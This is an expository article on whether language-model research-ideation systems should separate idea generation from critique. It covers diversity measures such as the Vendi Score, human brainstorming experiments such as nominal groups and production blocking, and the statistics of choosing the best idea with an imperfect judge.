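# Separating idea generation from critique when AI systems propose research directions

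## What is being separated, and how the results are measured

Language models now propose research projects as well as help people carry them out. A typical system reads papers on a topic, writes a batch of project ideas and passes the most promising ones to a researcher, or to another program that runs the experiments. The system's designer has to decide when the ideas are criticised, who or what criticises them, and whether the model that wrote them sees the objections. Designers often borrow a rule from human brainstorming: produce ideas first and judge them later. That rule was developed for people in meetings, and before asking whether it suits language models, we need to define what it would separate.

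As an example, suppose a laboratory asks a system for ways to make a language model less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with whatever the user believes. The system could return one polished proposal or thousands of rough ones, and it could criticise its ideas at every step or only at the end.

### Time, role and information

Separation in time, or deferred evaluation, means that nobody judges ideas until the generating stage is over. Separation by role means that a party other than the generator (the model that proposes ideas) does the criticism. That party may be a critic, who writes objections for use in a rewrite, or a judge, who scores or ranks ideas without changing their text. Separation by information, or independent generation, means that each person or model run works without seeing what the others have written or how their ideas scored.

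A meeting that opens with silent writing and closes with a vote by outsiders separates generation from critique in time, gives the two tasks to different people, and keeps participants from seeing each other's ideas while they write. People probably confuse these kinds of separation because such a meeting combines them, but each can occur without the others. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each research topic before ranking any of them. While generating, the model had the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt so that it would avoid repeating them. This setup separates generation from critique in time but in little else, since the model ranks its own ideas and writes new ones with the earlier titles in view.

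Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, tried several dialogues with no delay between generation and critique. In one, an agent (a model call with a fixed task) proposes ideas, a critic with a specialist persona such as "Physics-AI" objects immediately, and the proposer rewrites the ideas in response. Generation and critique are separated only by role. In another condition, a single model proposes ideas, objects to them and revises them. They ran this condition twenty times per topic with different random seeds. No run had access to another's output, so the runs were separated by information even though each one mixed generation and critique.

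To interpret similarity between proposals, we need to know which discussions were independent. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 50 discussions per topic for each setting they tested. Agents in the same discussion read each other's messages, but the 50 discussions had no contact. If proposals from different discussions are alike, copying between discussions cannot be the reason, so each group must have reached similar ideas separately.

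### Four designs for one request

The simplest design is a critique-revision loop in which one model criticises and revises its own idea. To reduce sycophancy, it might propose further training on conversations where the user states a false belief and the assistant politely refuses to agree. It then objects that a model trained this way could learn to contradict everybody, so it adds conversations in which the user is right, and in another pass it adds a better test. Each pass makes the proposal more sensible, but it remains a proposal about training conversations. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) compares the procedure to hill climbing, where a search that only steps upward can finish on a minor hill. The paper adds that models are often overconfident about their own wrong answers, which makes a model a questionable critic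 of its own ideas.

Another approach is to generate a large pool of ideas before judging any of them. The system writes thousands of short ideas about sycophancy, removes near-copies, expands the rest into full proposals and then compares them. Si and colleagues compared proposals in pairs over five rounds, matching those with similar running scores. They reasoned that only a small fraction of ideas would be good, so it made sense to generate many and search for those few. This design protects odd ideas from early rejection but doesn't use critique to improve them, and the results depend heavily on the judge.

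With independent drafts followed by discussion, five agents might each write a sycophancy proposal without seeing the others', then read all five and argue. Chen and colleagues tested a version modelled on the nominal group technique, a procedure for human meetings that begins with silent writing. They also tested a version in which agents talk only within small subgroups, which the system reshuffles at random every round. A leader agent then reads the latest rounds and writes the final proposal. The nominal-group version fully separates the agents by information at first, then deliberately ends the separation in the hope that their different starting points will survive long enough to be worth combining. The subgroup version keeps the agents partly separated during the discussion.

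The remaining design tests ideas immediately with small experiments. The system proposes a remedy for sycophancy, applies it to a small model within the hour, and counts how often that model abandons a correct answer when a simulated user pushes back. It then uses the count to choose what to try next. Such loops predate language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis before choosing again.

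Such a loop does not separate generation from critique in time. It separates them by role about as completely as possible, since the verdict comes from a measurement. The measurement has to be the right one, though, because a model that contradicted every user would do very well on the count above. The verdict is also often weaker than the word "experiment" suggests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found nine that feed results back into the next step. In seven of the nine, the feedback was a mechanical signal such as an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's mark. A benchmark score is a genuine result in machine-learning research, but an automated reviewer's mark is another opinion. The developers of the eighth system claimed a loop that their released material did not support. Only the ninth, which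 predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to select the next experiment.

Working systems mix these designs. The AI co-scientist, for instance, has agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses.

### Novelty, feasibility, quality and diversity

Novelty is how much an idea differs from existing work, as rated by experts or a judge. Reviewers using the form by Si and colleagues score it from 1 to 10. They give 1 when many existing ideas are the same, 5 when the differences are not enough for a new paper, 6 when they probably are, and 10 when the idea differs from all earlier ideas in a clever way. The score is a judgement about a text, which Ding and colleagues distinguish from the novelty of an idea that testing has shown to be both new and true.

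Feasibility is how likely it is that someone can carry out the idea with the stated resources. Si and colleagues specified a typical doctoral student in computer science with one to two months, plenty of paid access to commercial models, and few processors for training. Changing any of these would change the scores. Feasibility also depends on the individual researcher. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), research directions generated for one researcher appeared equally novel when given to another, but they were less executable and less comprehensible for the recipient.

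Quality is the least precisely defined of these terms. Shahhosseini and colleagues pair novelty with "value", which covers whether an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. Si and colleagues asked experts for an overall score tied to the acceptance standard of major conferences, with separate scores for excitement and for how well the idea was likely to work. Ueda and colleagues judged quality by which of two proposals GPT-4 preferred. Chen and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 score proposals on nine dimensions. Quality results can therefore differ between two studies simply because the raters were different, and all of these ratings are forecasts until someone runs the project.

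Diversity is how much the ideas in one pool differ from each other, so it is a property of the pool rather than of any single idea. Suppose a system returns 500 proposals about sycophancy, all of which have the model write out the case against the user's view before answering. They give this method different names, such as devil's-advocate prompting, adversarial reflection and counter-belief rehearsal. If nobody has published the method, a reviewer who reads any one proposal could fairly give it an 8 for novelty. All 500 could therefore score an 8, even though the pool contains only one idea. Ding and colleagues make the general point that a novelty score is based on comparing one candidate at a time with past work, so it doesn't measure overlap among the candidates.

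After Si and colleagues removed near-copies, about 5% of their 4,000 AI-generated ideas per topic remained, or roughly 200. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), when GPT-4 was given no examples, its product ideas were significantly more similar to each other than human ideas were. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) reports that AI output covers some regions of the idea space only sparsely, a pattern that persisted across 66 models. The same paper raises the possibility that human ideas might spread more widely only because people also produce more bad ones. Its title indicates that good human ideas occupy those regions too, but the concern is valid for any particular pool of ideas, so a diversity score should always be reported with a quality score.

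### Measuring the spread of a pool

Most measures start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a worked case, take three ideas about sycophancy. Ideas A and B are identical, and idea C is unrelated to them, with a similarity of 0. (Real proposals on one topic always share something, so an exact 0 is a simplification.)

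The share of non-duplicates, which Ueda and colleagues call the Non-Duplicate Ratio, is the number of ideas left after removing near-copies divided by the number at the start. Both they and Si and colleagues count two ideas as duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.8. In the worked example, idea B is removed, so two of the three ideas remain.

This share is hard to compare across studies because it falls as the pool grows. Ueda and colleagues kept 69% of the ideas that a single model generated without criticism, while Si and colleagues kept about 5% on the same seven topics. But Ueda's team generated 100 ideas per topic for each design, and Si's team generated 4,000. Pool size surely explains much of the gap, though it may not explain all of it, because the teams also used different models. The same caution applies to the pilot study in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against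 AI-Induced Homogenization*, where 24 directions, one per researcher, fell into 22 distinct groups. That result is weak evidence of wide variety, since 24 random draws from a stock of only 200 equally likely ideas would give between 22 and 23 different ones on average.

Mean pairwise distance avoids the cut-off. It takes 1 minus the cosine similarity for every pair of ideas and averages the results:

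mean pairwise distance = average over all pairs i < j of (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)),

where vᵢ is the embedding of idea i. The three pairs in the worked case have distances 0, 1 and 1, so the mean is 2/3. The measure loses its grip as diversity rises. In a large pool that splits evenly between two unrelated ideas it is about 0.5; with four ideas it is 0.75, with eight 0.875, and it can never pass 1. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, give this flattening as one reason for wanting something better.

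Shannon entropy works on categories. Someone sorts the ideas into kinds, and p꜀ is the share of the pool that falls into category c:

H = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀.

Entropy (H) is 0 when every idea falls in one category, and it rises with the number of categories and with how evenly the ideas are spread across them. It does not measure how different the categories are from each other. If two thirds of the ideas fall in one category and one third in another, H is about 0.64. Raising e to that power gives about 1.89, which can be read as an effective number of categories.

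The Vendi Score does the same without the sorting. Write the similarities of all n ideas in an n-by-n table K, with 1 down the diagonal, and divide the table by n. The eigenvalues p₁, …, pₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares of the pool, one for each independent direction in which the ideas vary. Then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with 0 ln 0 counted as 0.

In the worked case, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). K/3 scales the vector (1, 1, 0) by 2/3, (0, 0, 1) by 1/3 and (1, −1, 0) by 0, so its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score is exp(0.637), or about 1.89. It equals the exponential of the entropy here because every similarity is 0 or 1. The Vendi Score also handles similarities between 0 and 1, so two ideas with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 ideas.

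| Measure | Three unrelated ideas | Two identical, one unrelated | Three identical ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of non-duplicates | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Vendi Score | 3 | 1.89 | 1 |

An effective number depends on how evenly the pool covers the distinct ideas, as well as how many there are. Adding one more copy of A to the worked case lowers the Vendi Score from 1.89 to 1.75, although the laboratory can still choose between the same two ideas. For someone who wants to pick the single best project, the number of distinct ideas may matter more than evenness.

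Two studies tested how well diversity measures work. Chen and colleagues showed five doctoral students pairs of proposal sets and asked which set was more diverse. The Vendi Score matched the majority in 87% of comparisons and mean pairwise distance in 81%, a small difference. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built collections of 10,000 items whose number of categories, evenness or distance between categories rose in known steps, then checked whether 21 measures put the collections in the right order. They advise against mean pairwise distance altogether. Their best overall choice was Graph Entropy, which first links the items into a network, followed by the Vendi Score. However, their real texts were single sentences from Wikipedia, which are much shorter than research proposals.

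The results of every embedding measure depend partly on the embedding model. Differences in wording can be mistaken for differences in substance, so *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* had a language model rephrase all 400 of its ideas and compared the similarities before and after. Chen and colleagues scored the same proposals with two embedding models. Their most diverse type of group got a Vendi Score of 8.08 with one and 5.85 with the other. The most and least diverse of the five group types were the same under both models, but two in the middle swapped places. Vendi Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and small gaps within one study deserve little weight.

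## Experiments on human groups: withholding criticism, working alone and choosing later

The advice to generate first and judge later comes from Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive whose book *Applied Imagination* (1953) made brainstorming popular. Osborn set four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, criticise nothing, welcome wild ideas, and combine or improve on others' suggestions. He believed that people habitually hold ideas back, and that a longer list would contain more good ones. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, illustrates this with an example in which one idea in fifty is excellent, so a list of a hundred is more likely to contain an excellent idea than a list of twenty.

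Osborn claimed that withholding criticism yields more good ideas. He also claimed, in the 1957 edition of his book, that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. These claims need separate evidence, because a person working alone can withhold judgement and a group can criticise ideas from the start. The second claim turned out to be badly wrong, while the evidence on the first is thinner and more mixed than its fame suggests.

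### Withholding criticism

The usual evidence for the ban on criticism is a 1959 experiment by Parnes and Meadow, who found that people given brainstorming instructions produced more ideas than people without them. Feinberg and Nemeth write in *The “rules” of brainstorming* that the rules improved performance in most studies, and they cite this one as an example. Parnes and Meadow also found a correlation of 0.69 between the number of ideas and the number that a rater judged both highly original and highly useful. Some of that correlation arises because a longer list tends to contain more ideas of every kind.

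Comparing all four brainstorming rules with no rules can't isolate the effect of withholding criticism, because one of the rules asks for as many ideas as possible, and Rietzschel lists several studies in which that request alone raised output. Having more ideas also doesn't necessarily mean having more excellent ones. In *The Effects of Brainstorming Instructions and Cohesiveness on Group Problem Solving*, Ruh (1967) gave five problems to 32 groups of four men and gave brainstorming instructions to half the groups. The instructed groups had more ideas on all five problems but more superior solutions on only one. The best support for deferring judgement itself may be a 1988 study by Bartis, Szymanski and Harkins, in which, according to Rietzschel, it raised the average quality of people's ideas.

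*The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) reports a better test of the ban. The experimenters asked 52 groups of five women in Berkeley and 39 groups of five students in Paris how to reduce local traffic congestion. One member of each group took notes while the other four talked for twenty minutes. Some groups heard only the task. The rest also heard that the way to find good solutions is to find many, and that they should say whatever came to mind. The experimenters then told some of these groups not to criticise anyone's ideas and the others to debate and even criticise them, which was the only difference between the two sets of instructions.

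Across both countries, groups that heard only the task averaged 17.9 ideas, groups told not to criticise averaged 21.2, and groups told to criticise averaged 23.1. The gap between the last two was not statistically significant. Going by the test statistic, the instruction about criticism accounts for about 3% of the variation among those groups. Groups told to criticise did significantly better than groups told not to only on a combined measure, which adds a quarter of the group's total to the number of ideas each person wrote down afterwards. The averages on that measure were 7.44 and 6.85, with a p-value just under 0.04. This result is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the analysis treats the four people in each group as independent observations although they share a group total.

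Nemeth and colleagues provide good evidence that permission to criticise does not ruin brainstorming, but they do not show that criticism improves it. If the ban on criticism mattered as much as Osborn thought, groups told to break it should have done clearly worse, but in both countries they did slightly better. The evidence is also limited because the researchers counted ideas without rating them, and varied what they told groups about criticism without reporting how much the groups then criticised.

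Nemeth and colleagues consider several explanations. Permission to criticise might make people less afraid of criticism, or breaking a rule of politeness might be liberating in itself. They favour the explanation that competing views make people think more widely. They mean genuine disagreement, and they cite earlier experiments in which a sincere dissenter stimulated more creative thought than someone playing devil's advocate.

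### Working alone

Taylor, Berry and Block tested the second claim in 1958 with 96 men. Twelve groups of four and 48 individuals worked on the same three problems in the same order, all under Osborn's rules. The experimenters then randomly sorted the individuals into twelve nominal groups of four. Members of a nominal group work alone, and the experimenter pools their ideas afterwards, counting repeated ideas once. The pooled total is an estimate of what four people would produce if talking neither helped nor hurt them.

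The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups and did better on three measures that gave extra weight to good ideas. Everyone in the experiment followed the rule against criticism, so Taylor and colleagues tested the effect of talking together, and their result can't show whether delaying judgement improves ideas. It therefore doesn't refute brainstorming in general, though people sometimes take it that way.

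Experience with research did not help the groups much. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, recruited 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company. Each person worked on some problems alone and on others in a team of four. In 23 of the 24 teams, the members produced more different ideas when they worked alone, with no loss of quality. This design is stronger than Taylor's in one respect, because it compares the same people working alone and in a group.

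Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 experiments comparing nominal groups with talking groups. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them. The other four found no difference, and all used groups of only two people. One experiment with groups of five, seven and nine found that the gap widened with size. In 1991, Mullen, Johnson and Salas statistically pooled the existing studies in a meta-analysis and again found that people produce more when they work apart. Training narrows the gap without closing it. Blomstrom (2000), in *The Effects of Training on Brainstorming*, found that trained groups outperformed untrained ones, but nominal groups still produced more than talking groups.

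The evidence on quality is less clear. All six studies on Diehl and Stroebe's list that added up the quality scores of every idea favoured nominal groups, but a longer list gets a larger total. Studies that used average quality or the number of good or original ideas gave inconsistent results, sometimes within one experiment. The safe conclusion is that people working alone produce more ideas of about the same average quality, which usually means more good ideas and also more bad ones to sort through.

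### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find the cause, and considered three explanations. In production blocking, only one person can speak at a time, so the others have to wait. Evaluation apprehension, or fear of judgement, makes people keep quiet about ideas that others might disapprove of, even when criticism is forbidden. In free riding, people make less effort because ideas are pooled and no one can tell who contributed what.

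The first experiment tested free riding on 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17, who had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some talked in groups of four and others worked alone, with their ideas later pooled into "nominal" groups. In each arrangement, the experimenters told half the boys that their individual performances would be compared, and the other half that only the pooled total mattered. If free riding were the main problem, talking groups should have come close to nominal groups when the boys expected individual assessment. Individual assessment raised the talking groups' output from 24 ideas to 32, but nominal groups produced 65 under pooled assessment and 84 under individual assessment. Whether the boys talked or worked alone accounted for 83% of the variance in output, and the type of assessment for about 8%.

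This was also the only one of the four experiments in which the researchers rated quality. Average originality and feasibility did not differ significantly between the conditions, but nominal groups had many more good ideas, which scored highest on one scale and at least second-highest on the other. Under individual assessment, nominal groups averaged 13.3 good ideas, compared with 3.0 for talking groups. The correlation between the number of ideas and the number of good ones was 0.82, and the researchers decided that further ratings weren't worthwhile.

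The second experiment was about fear of judgement. Thirty-six male psychology students brainstormed alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, others believed that a psychology class would later watch them on video, and the rest had no such audience. Averaged over the topics, students without an audience produced about 46 ideas in fifteen minutes, and students with either kind of audience produced about 26. Expecting to be judged cut their output by more than 40%, even though nobody criticised them. Because this effect is large, the experiment supports Osborn's first claim better than most of the studies people cite for it.

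Other studies of fear had different results. Maginn and Harris used a similar mirror in 1980 and found no effect. In *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992), a thesis that tested 171 students in groups of three, evaluation by outsiders made no significant difference, but less blocking led to significantly more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe tested whether the topic explained the conflict, since people may hide an unpopular opinion more readily than a silly idea. The audience reduced output by similar amounts on controversial and uncontroversial topics.

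Their third experiment, with 64 students, tested the effects of fear and talking together. If members of a talking group are already afraid of each other, adding judges should hurt them less than it hurts people who work alone. Nominal groups averaged 82 ideas and talking groups 41. The judges reduced output overall, but only among students who expected to be assessed individually. They seemed to hurt those working alone more, as the fear explanation predicts, but this difference was far from statistically significant. With only two groups in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

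In the last experiment, some students had to wait to speak even though they were not working in a group. Sixty students worked on how to reduce unemployment in Germany. In three of the five conditions, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and four lights, one for each student in a set of four. Each light came on when its student spoke and went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. Some students could speak only when all the lights were off, as if waiting for a gap in a conversation, and others were allowed to ignore the lights.

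| Condition | Has to wait while others speak | Hears the others' ideas | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed, earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 102.7 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Whether people had to wait explained 96% of the variance between the conditions. The students in the third row of the table could not hear each other, so they had no reason to fear the others' reactions and could not be distracted by the others' ideas. They still produced less than half as many ideas as the students who could speak freely. Free riding can't explain the gap, because everyone expected to be assessed individually. The experiment had only three sets of four people per condition, but the difference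 is so large that the small sample matters less than it did in the third experiment.

Talk filled 73% of the group sessions, and groups tended to run out of ideas before the end. Diehl and Stroebe use this to answer the objection that four people working alone for fifteen minutes have an hour of speaking time between them, while a group has only fifteen minutes. Waiting seems to interfere with thinking of ideas as well as saying them. The researchers suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory and so stop developing new ones while they wait, or that they relax when others can fill the silence.

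Later work mostly kept this conclusion. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review by Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, still identifies blocking as the major cause and describes a cognitive model of why its effects are so severe. According to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, other people's ideas may even stimulate thought once technology removes the waiting, for example by letting everyone type at once. But Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful remedies had raised group members only to the level they would have reached alone. They attribute the continued use of group brainstorming to an "illusion of group effectivity".

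### Writing first and meeting afterwards

Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. A procedure of this kind already existed. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven had developed the nominal group technique, which takes its name from nominal groups but does bring people together. It usually has five steps:

1. The facilitator explains the purpose of the meeting and the question.
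2. Everyone writes down ideas in silence for about ten minutes.
3. Each person in turn reads out one idea, and the facilitator records it. The rounds continue until nobody has anything left. There is no debate, but people may add ideas that the list brings to mind.
4. The group discusses the list for clarification, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. Members may combine ideas or add new ones, but they eliminate nothing.
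5. Each member privately ranks the ideas, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

Silent writing avoids production blocking because everybody works at once. Reading in turn makes it harder for one person to dominate or for another to contribute nothing, and private ranking protects members who disagree with the majority. Nemeth and colleagues note that Osborn wanted to protect people from conflict, while proponents of this technique worry that ordinary groups avoid conflict too much and spend their time on whatever is uncontroversial.

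In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq compared the nominal group technique with ordinary discussion and with the Delphi method, in which participants never meet. They answer a questionnaire separately, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Both structured methods produced more ideas than discussion did. Members of the nominal groups also participated more evenly than members of discussion groups and were more satisfied with their ideas and their efficiency. Because the study compared whole procedures, its results support the technique as a whole but don't show which step produced these benefits. Experiments on choosing ideas have also shown that satisfaction is a poor substitute for quality.

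### Choosing from the pool

If a group ends up developing one idea, the extra ideas help only if someone recognises the best of them. For decades, most researchers measured the ideas people produced but not how well they chose among them. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, had groups generate ideas and then choose among them. Rietzschel's thesis gives a full account of the experiment.

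The participants were 138 psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, in sets of three. They suggested improvements to teaching in their department and then picked their four best ideas. Members of talking groups did both tasks together, while members of nominal groups worked alone. A rater who did not know which condition an idea came from scored its originality and feasibility from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped four sets that had not followed instructions, which left 42 to analyse.

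As usual, nominal groups produced more ideas than talking groups, averaging 57 compared with 27. The type of group accounted for about 61% of the variance left after the other factors. Nominal groups also had about three times as many ideas that were above average in both originality and feasibility (13.1 compared with 4.2). But the ideas they selected were no better than those the talking groups selected. In both kinds of group, the selected ideas did not differ significantly in overall quality from the pool they came from, so the students chose about as well as they would have at random. The number of high-quality ideas in a pool was almost uncorrelated with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of the ideas selected.

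The students did not notice that talking groups produced half as many ideas as nominal groups. Members of talking groups rated their satisfaction with the selected ideas at 7.4 on a nine-point scale, while members of nominal groups rated theirs at 6.6. A designer who asked users which procedure they preferred would therefore have chosen the less productive one.

The experiment also varied how strictly generating ideas was separated from choosing among them. Half the groups received the instructions for choosing only after they had finished generating. The other half knew about both tasks from the start and could alternate between them. Nominal groups that could alternate produced more ideas, averaging 68 compared with 46 under strict separation, partly because they had no half-hour limit and spent longer on ideas. The researchers had expected combining the tasks to hold back the flow of ideas.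 Talking groups did generate ideas more slowly when they knew that a choice was coming, at 0.8 a minute instead of 1.3, but they ended with similar totals.

The video recordings showed that every set that was free to alternate between generating and selecting ideas still generated all its ideas before selecting any. The experiment therefore compared imposed deferral of evaluation with voluntary deferral. It is evidence that people working alone don't need a strict barrier between the stages, but it didn't test what happens when someone evaluates each idea as they think of it, which is the arrangement most like a critique-revision loop.

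Other experiments on selection had mixed results. Rietzschel describes a 2003 experiment by Putman and Paulus in which groups of three generated ideas either together or alone, then chose five together. Groups whose members had generated ideas alone chose more original ones. Faure ran a similar experiment in 2004 and found no difference in the quality of the choices. So a better pool of ideas only sometimes leads to better choices. Stroebe and colleagues also report that people favour feasible ideas over original ones, which may be the wrong preference for research.

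The most encouraging result for a mixed procedure comes from Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), who compared groups that worked together throughout with hybrid groups, whose members worked alone before meeting. They argue that anyone who will develop only the best ideas should not judge a process by average quality alone, because the number of ideas, how widely their quality varies and how well the group can recognise its best ones also matter. The hybrid groups generated more ideas and better ones, and were slightly better at identifying their best. Their evaluations had a very weak positive correlation with those of independent raters, while the other groups' evaluations had none.

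Girotra and colleagues also tested Osborn's fourth rule, which encourages people to build on each other's suggestions. Teams that did so produced no more ideas than others, and the ideas that built on earlier ones were no better. This gives reason to doubt any procedure that relies on discussion to improve a first draft, although a few minutes of conversation about a product is very different from a researcher's careful objections to an experimental design.

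### Which human causes could carry over to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model, so their relevance to one has to be inferred, separately for each cause of the human results. If working alone helps people for a reason that doesn't apply to models, a designer can't use the size of the human effect to predict the effect on a model.

Waiting to speak has no plausible counterpart in AI systems. Designers can run many model calls at the same time. When one call must follow another, no processing is under way that waiting could interrupt, and the call's input stays intact. Taking turns therefore slows a discussion between models but doesn't cause ideas to be lost. Waiting explained nearly all of the difference between conditions in Diehl and Stroebe's last experiment, so the near-doubling of output in human nominal groups gives no reason to expect a similar gain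 from models.

It is less clear whether fear of judgement applies to AI models, but something like self-censorship could arise even if they cannot be afraid. Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, so a prompt that mentions strict reviewers might push a model toward proposals that such reviewers usually accept. For example, a model asked for remedies for sycophancy and warned that judges will score feasibility might leave out an unfamiliar training method and suggest another change to the prompt. A designer could test for this by making the same request with and without the warning and comparing the two pools of proposals.

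Free riding probably has only a superficial counterpart among AI agents. An agent that agrees with the previous speaker and adds a minor detail might look lazy, but a model has no energy to save for later, and it is more likely imitating the way people write in meetings. Telling it that someone will assess its individual contribution might still change its output, but that would be a response to the wording and not evidence of a motive.

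Copying from text already in the prompt is the most plausible counterpart. A language model's choice of each word depends on everything in its prompt, so a proposal already there can make related proposals more likely. In Diehl and Stroebe's last experiment, hearing the others made no significant difference to how many ideas people produced when they had to wait their turn. The experiment did not measure how much the ideas differed, however, so participants may have converged in ways that the count missed. People need separation so that they can work at the same time, whereas models may need it to keep them from reading each other's drafts. Reading is not always harmful, though, since Si and colleagues put earlier titles in the prompt to avoid repetition.

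Separate runs of one model also lack the different educations and memories that members of a nominal group bring. The runs share the same training and differ only through random sampling and whatever the designer changes in the prompts. Keeping them apart prevents copying but can't supply different knowledge, so pooling their ideas could help much less than pooling people's ideas does. Experiments in which model agents follow the nominal group technique can test this directly.

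In human groups, devil's advocates seem to stimulate less thought than sincere dissenters do, and the same may be true of a model told to object, since it is also playing a part. One possible reason is that people respond differently to someone they know is acting, in which case the effect might not carry over to a model that simply receives a list of objections. Another is that sincere objections are themselves better, because a person who really disagrees has noticed something. If so, a critic with different training or different evidence would be more useful than a copy of the generator told to be harsh.

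The difficulty of choosing carries over most easily to AI systems, because it depends more on arithmetic than on psychology. If a judge picks at random, the expected quality of the choice is the average quality of the pool, regardless of the pool's size or who wrote the ideas.

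## The statistics of judging a pool after it is complete

Waiting for a complete pool helps only if the judge can tell good ideas from bad ones, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The expected quality of the chosen idea

Suppose a system produces n independent ideas for reducing sycophancy. Their true quality, meaning what a laboratory would gain by carrying them out, is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. A judge scores each idea, and the scores are also normally distributed and have correlation r with quality. If an idea scores z standard deviations above the average, its expected quality is m + r s z.

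The judge picks the idea with the highest z. Let e(n) be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then

expected quality of the chosen idea = m + r s e(n).

The formula combines the four quantities that *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) identifies as the ones that matter. It multiplies r, s and e(n), so the gain over an average idea is zero if the judge has no insight, however large the pool, or if the ideas are identical, however good the judge. The table shows this gain in units of s, which is r e(n).

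| Ideas in the pool | e(n) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

With r = 0.3, going from 10 ideas to 100 raises the gain from 0.46s to 0.75s. Doubling r to 0.6 with 10 ideas raises it to 0.92s. A judge with r = 0.3 would need between 500 and 600 ideas to match that.

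The formula uses the correlation r among ideas that compete with each other, and it is easy to measure the wrong one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores for chatbot answers with reference scores on 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to have good answers. Choosing the top-scored of four answers captured 21% of the gain from a perfect choice, a little less than the 27% the formula predicts. A judge of research ideas could look better than it is in the same way if someone tested it across many topics and then used it to choose among ideas on a single topic.

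Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so answers often tied. When Landesberg had it compare answers in pairs, it achieved 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%. But that test included some very easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent with four answers to choose from.

### More ideas or more judging

A laboratory that can collect 100 judgements could score 100 ideas once or 10 ideas ten times. If one score has r = 0.3 and repeated scores have independent errors, averaging ten of them raises r to about 0.71. The gain is then 1.09s, compared with 0.75s from scoring 100 ideas once. But judges may share training or tastes, which can make their errors correlate. If their errors about an idea correlate at 0.5, averaging ten scores raises r only to 0.39, and adding more such judges could not raise it above about 0.41. The gain from scoring 10 ideas ten times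 is then 0.60s, so the laboratory would do better to score 100 ideas once.

Arbuzov (2026) expresses this in *Decision System Engineering* as an effective number of judges. When k judges have biases that correlate at ρ, they remove bias as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. An error that is the same for every idea doesn't affect the choice, because adding a point to every proposal's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

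*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) also reports that a stronger evaluator with fewer candidate answers can do better than a weaker one with many. The weaker evaluator became more likely to choose badly as the number of candidates rose to between 16 and 64. In the normal model, a larger pool never makes the expected choice worse, so this result is a warning about judges that occasionally make very large errors. A larger pool is more likely to contain a proposal with a feature that completely fools the judge.

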